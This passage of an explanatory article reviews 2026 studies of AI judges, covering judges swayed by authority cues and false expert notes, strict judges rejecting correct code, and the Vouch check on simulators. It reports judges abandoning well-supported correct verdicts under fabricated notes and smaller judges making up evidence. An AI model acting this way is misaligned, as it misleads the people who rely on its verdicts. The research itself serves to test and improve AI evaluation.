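When asked to review the claim about customers by itself, all six models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the interval as suspiciously narrow but still gave the source heavy weight. The other sources put the share at about 82% and this source put it at 49%, and the model settled on 52% to 55%, an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

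For another flaw, in a marketing example, no model succeeded more than 23% of the time, even in isolation. The models may not have known enough statistics for that example.

A checklist naming the exact statistical checks led some models to discount impossible statistics more than valid ones, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism and doesn't teach a model to distinguish good statistics from bad. A general instruction to think critically made little difference. With the checklist, the influence of impossible statistics on GPT-5.4 fell from 0.48 to 0.26, while that of valid ones fell only from 0.58 to 0.54. For Claude Opus 4.5, the drops were from 0.67 to 0.28 and from 0.68 to 0.50. For three of the other models, the checklist barely changed the influence of impossible statistics or increased it. Writing such a checklist also requires knowing which flaws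 to look for.

### Cues in the judge's instructions

Changing only the prompt can change an AI judge's verdict on code. In *Bias in the Loop* (April 2026), Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard showed judges two pieces of code, one better than the other, and varied only the wording around them. The cues included appeals to authority and hints that one version was a refinement. Such cues often raised accuracy when they favoured the better code and lowered it sharply when they favoured the worse. The largest swing they report for a GPT-based judge came from a distracting cue, which cut its accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 62.5%.

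Cosmetic changes to the code can have a similar effect. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality, describes a study in which renaming variables and adding comments shifted judges' scores, even when the judges had to write tests first.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges resist such cues when they can run the program and see what happens. The tests, in November 2026, used four judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge decided whether an AI agent had completed its task, on about 980 items from five datasets. It judged every item three times, and the majority of its three verdicts counted as its decision.

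The researchers then repeated the judgements, adding a note that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The correct verdicts came from separate automatic checks that the judges did not see.

| Judge | Correct verdicts reversed after the note | Wrong verdicts corrected after the note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) |
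| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) |

All four judges abandoned a larger share of their wrong verdicts than of their right ones, so the evidence they had gathered did offer some protection. They still abandoned many correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate judge without the note, abandoned more than a third of its correct verdicts.

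Changing a verdict after such a note can be rational, because the judge could not know that the note was invented. Suppose the judge is right 75% of the time, the expert is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the expert is three times as likely to be right, so the judge should usually follow the expert.

That defence fails if the judge's own evidence is nearly conclusive. In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed the records and judged the task a success with 0.99 confidence. Taken at face value, that means odds of 99 to 1, and disagreement from an expert who is right nine times in ten lowers them only to 11 to 1. With the note, the judge confirmed the same 200 records and acknowledged that the evidence strongly indicated success, but deferred to the expert.

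In other cases, the judge relied on the same facts but weighed them differently. One agent's research answer cited a Wikipedia page in a footnote without giving its web address. The judge accepted the answer in all three runs without the note, treating the footnote as a sufficient reference. When the note was included, it treated the missing address as a fault and failed the answer in all three runs.

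Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models sort the harmful reversals by cause. For 75% of the reversals by Claude Opus 4.7 and 67% of those by Claude Sonnet 4.6, the panel found that the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion before overriding it. The smaller judges more often stopped looking too early or made up evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 was itself on the panel, so these shares are somewhat uncertain.

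### Cues that resemble a check result

Another test in the same study is closer to the case of a judge that sees a pass. Brown and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.6 that somebody had found certain kinds of error in an agent's work. Of the error types it had previously left unmarked, it now marked 80% as present when they credited the claim to a domain expert, 54% when they credited it to an automated checker, and 38% when they credited it to another AI judge.

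A claim from an automated checker therefore strongly influences an AI judge, though less than an expert's claim does. In this test, however, the checker reported faults, and they were in the same properties that the judge was rating.

The wording also mattered. When the note asked the judge to verify the errors instead of asserting that they existed, the judge marked only 22% to 24% of the remaining types. In a comparison of claims by an automated checker, the share was 62% when the claim used "definitely" and 22% when it used "possibly". Showing a judge a plain record of which tests passed, and asking it to examine everything else, is therefore probably safer than telling it confidently that the work is sound.

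On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The reverse was true on SWE-bench Verified, the set of coding repairs. There, a false note that the work met all requirements made the judges accept 36% of the failed repairs they had correctly rejected, while a false note of failure made them reject 21% of the repairs they had correctly accepted. Judges of code may therefore be especially easily swayed by a report that the work passed.

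A one-line warning gave the best protection. Brown and colleagues told the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that any earlier review might be unreliable and that it should decide from the evidence. With the warning, the judge reversed 5% of its correct verdicts instead of 18%, but it also corrected only 12% of its wrong ones instead of 30%. If the judge gets 75 of 100 items right and is then shown notes that always disagree with it, it would reverse about 14 correct verdicts and correct seven or eight wrong ones without the warning. With the warning, it would reverse about four and correct three. The warning is worth adding if earlier reviews are often wrong, but if they are reliable, the lost corrections could outweigh the mistakes it prevents.

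### Judges that reject sound work

Without any cue, AI judges are often too strict, though the studies so far might suggest that they are gullible. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (March 2026), Jin and Chen asked five models whether short programs met their written requirements, without letting them run any code. They used more than 700 tasks, each with a correct and a faulty version of the code. The models frequently rejected correct programs.

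Jin and Chen found that models made more misjudgements when the prompt asked for more. Their prompts asked for a yes or no, for a verdict with an explanation, or for a verdict, an explanation and a corrected program. Asking a model to explain and fix faults may lead it to report some even in a program that has none.

*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) likewise finds that AI judges tend to score programs too low but rank them fairly well. Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest, so newer judges may reject fewer programs.

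An overly strict judge can still become falsely confident, because it can start with too low an estimate that a program is correct and then raise it too far when it sees a pass. But strictness affects whether the increase does harm. If the judge wrongly doubts a correct program, a pass on relevant tests is good reason to raise its estimate. Jin and Chen use test results this way in their remedy. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, a filter runs both versions on tests, so that the rejection depends on an observable difference.

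### Answering only what the checks cover

A judge can also avoid false confidence by withholding a verdict on any question that no check addresses. If it had only functional test results, it could report on function but would have to give no verdict on security. In November 2026, Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues tried this idea on *simulators* in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*. Simulators are programs that imitate a process, such as handling loan applications, and people use them to ask what would happen if something changed.

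Developers usually check a simulator by comparing its output with past records. In one set of loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. A language model wrote a simulator that ignored the recorded time and always used one day. The simulator reproduced every recorded outcome, but when it was run for a hypothetical applicant who finished in one second, it still added a full day.

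For the form, a correct simulator computes finish = start + recorded time, and the faulty one computes finish = start + one day. The recorded time is one day in every past case, so the two formulas agree on all of them, and no number of similar records would distinguish them. Answering a question about an intervention requires the output at a value that the records do not contain, where the formulas differ.

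The researchers' software, Vouch, releases an answer only if the question describes a possible change and the simulator reproduces the records for the period in question. The simulator must also not have failed an earlier test of the same kind of change. At least one test that exercises this kind of change must then pass, and none may fail.

The tests can be run without knowing the right answer to the user's question. For the loan form, Vouch makes another applicant take an hour longer. To pass, a simulator must change that applicant's results without changing anything that happened before the form. The faulty simulator fails because its output stays the same.

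A harder question was when a loan case would end if a decision point sent 30% of cases one way and 70% the other. The records include the random number that settled each past decision, so the new percentages determine which cases switch routes. The correct answer was 207,014 seconds. Six simulators returned 47,253 seconds, the value in the records, because they did not apply the new percentages. Vouch withheld the answer after detecting that another case should have switched routes but had not.

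Abdul-Muumin and colleagues tested 62 simulators, written by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and covering loans, a pharmacy, manufacturing and computer operations. Each row of the table covers the same 7,056 simulator-question pairs.

| Condition for releasing an answer | Pairs with a released answer | Wrong answers released | Error rate of released answers | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
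| The platform that built the simulator accepted it | 90.0% | 277 | 4.4% | 0 |
| It also reproduces the relevant records | 85.1% | 207 | 3.4% | 277 |
| Vouch trusts the answer | 80.1% | 5 | 0.1% | 430 |

Vouch withheld 202 more wrong answers than the check against records did, but also 153 more correct ones. That is a good trade if a wrong answer would be harmful, for instance if a manager would hire staff based on it. It is less attractive if the user can easily spot a mistake.

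Vouch's benefit came almost entirely from one of the three platforms that built the simulators. On the other two, it caught no more wrong answers than the check against records did. Most of the wrong answers (195 of 277) followed a change in routing percentages, which the researchers had written a test for. General tests on randomly chosen inputs left 205 wrong answers, nearly as many as the check against records did. The choice of tests therefore matters more than their number, and someone has to anticipate each kind of question.

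Two Claude Haiku judges accepted more wrong answers than Vouch did. The first read the code and the question, and it accepted 20 wrong answers among 2,028, compared with three for Vouch when both released the same number of answers. The second could run the simulator but did so in only 42% of cases. It accepted eight wrong answers among 679, while Vouch accepted none. A Claude Sonnet judge accepted no wrong answers in a sample of 101 and released 94% of the sample, compared with 84% for Vouch. But the sample held at most four wrong answers, too few to show which is safer.

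Vouch was least useful when the rules of the process changed. Abdul-Muumin and colleagues added one worker to a team and ran the old simulators on the new records. With only the platform's check, the simulators answered 94% of the questions, and 47% of those answers were wrong. All the simulators failed to reproduce the new records, so Vouch withheld every answer, including the correct ones. A simpler rule did better here. It released an answer only if Claude Haiku reached the same one by reading the rules and records without a simulator, and it answered 47% of the questions without a mistake.
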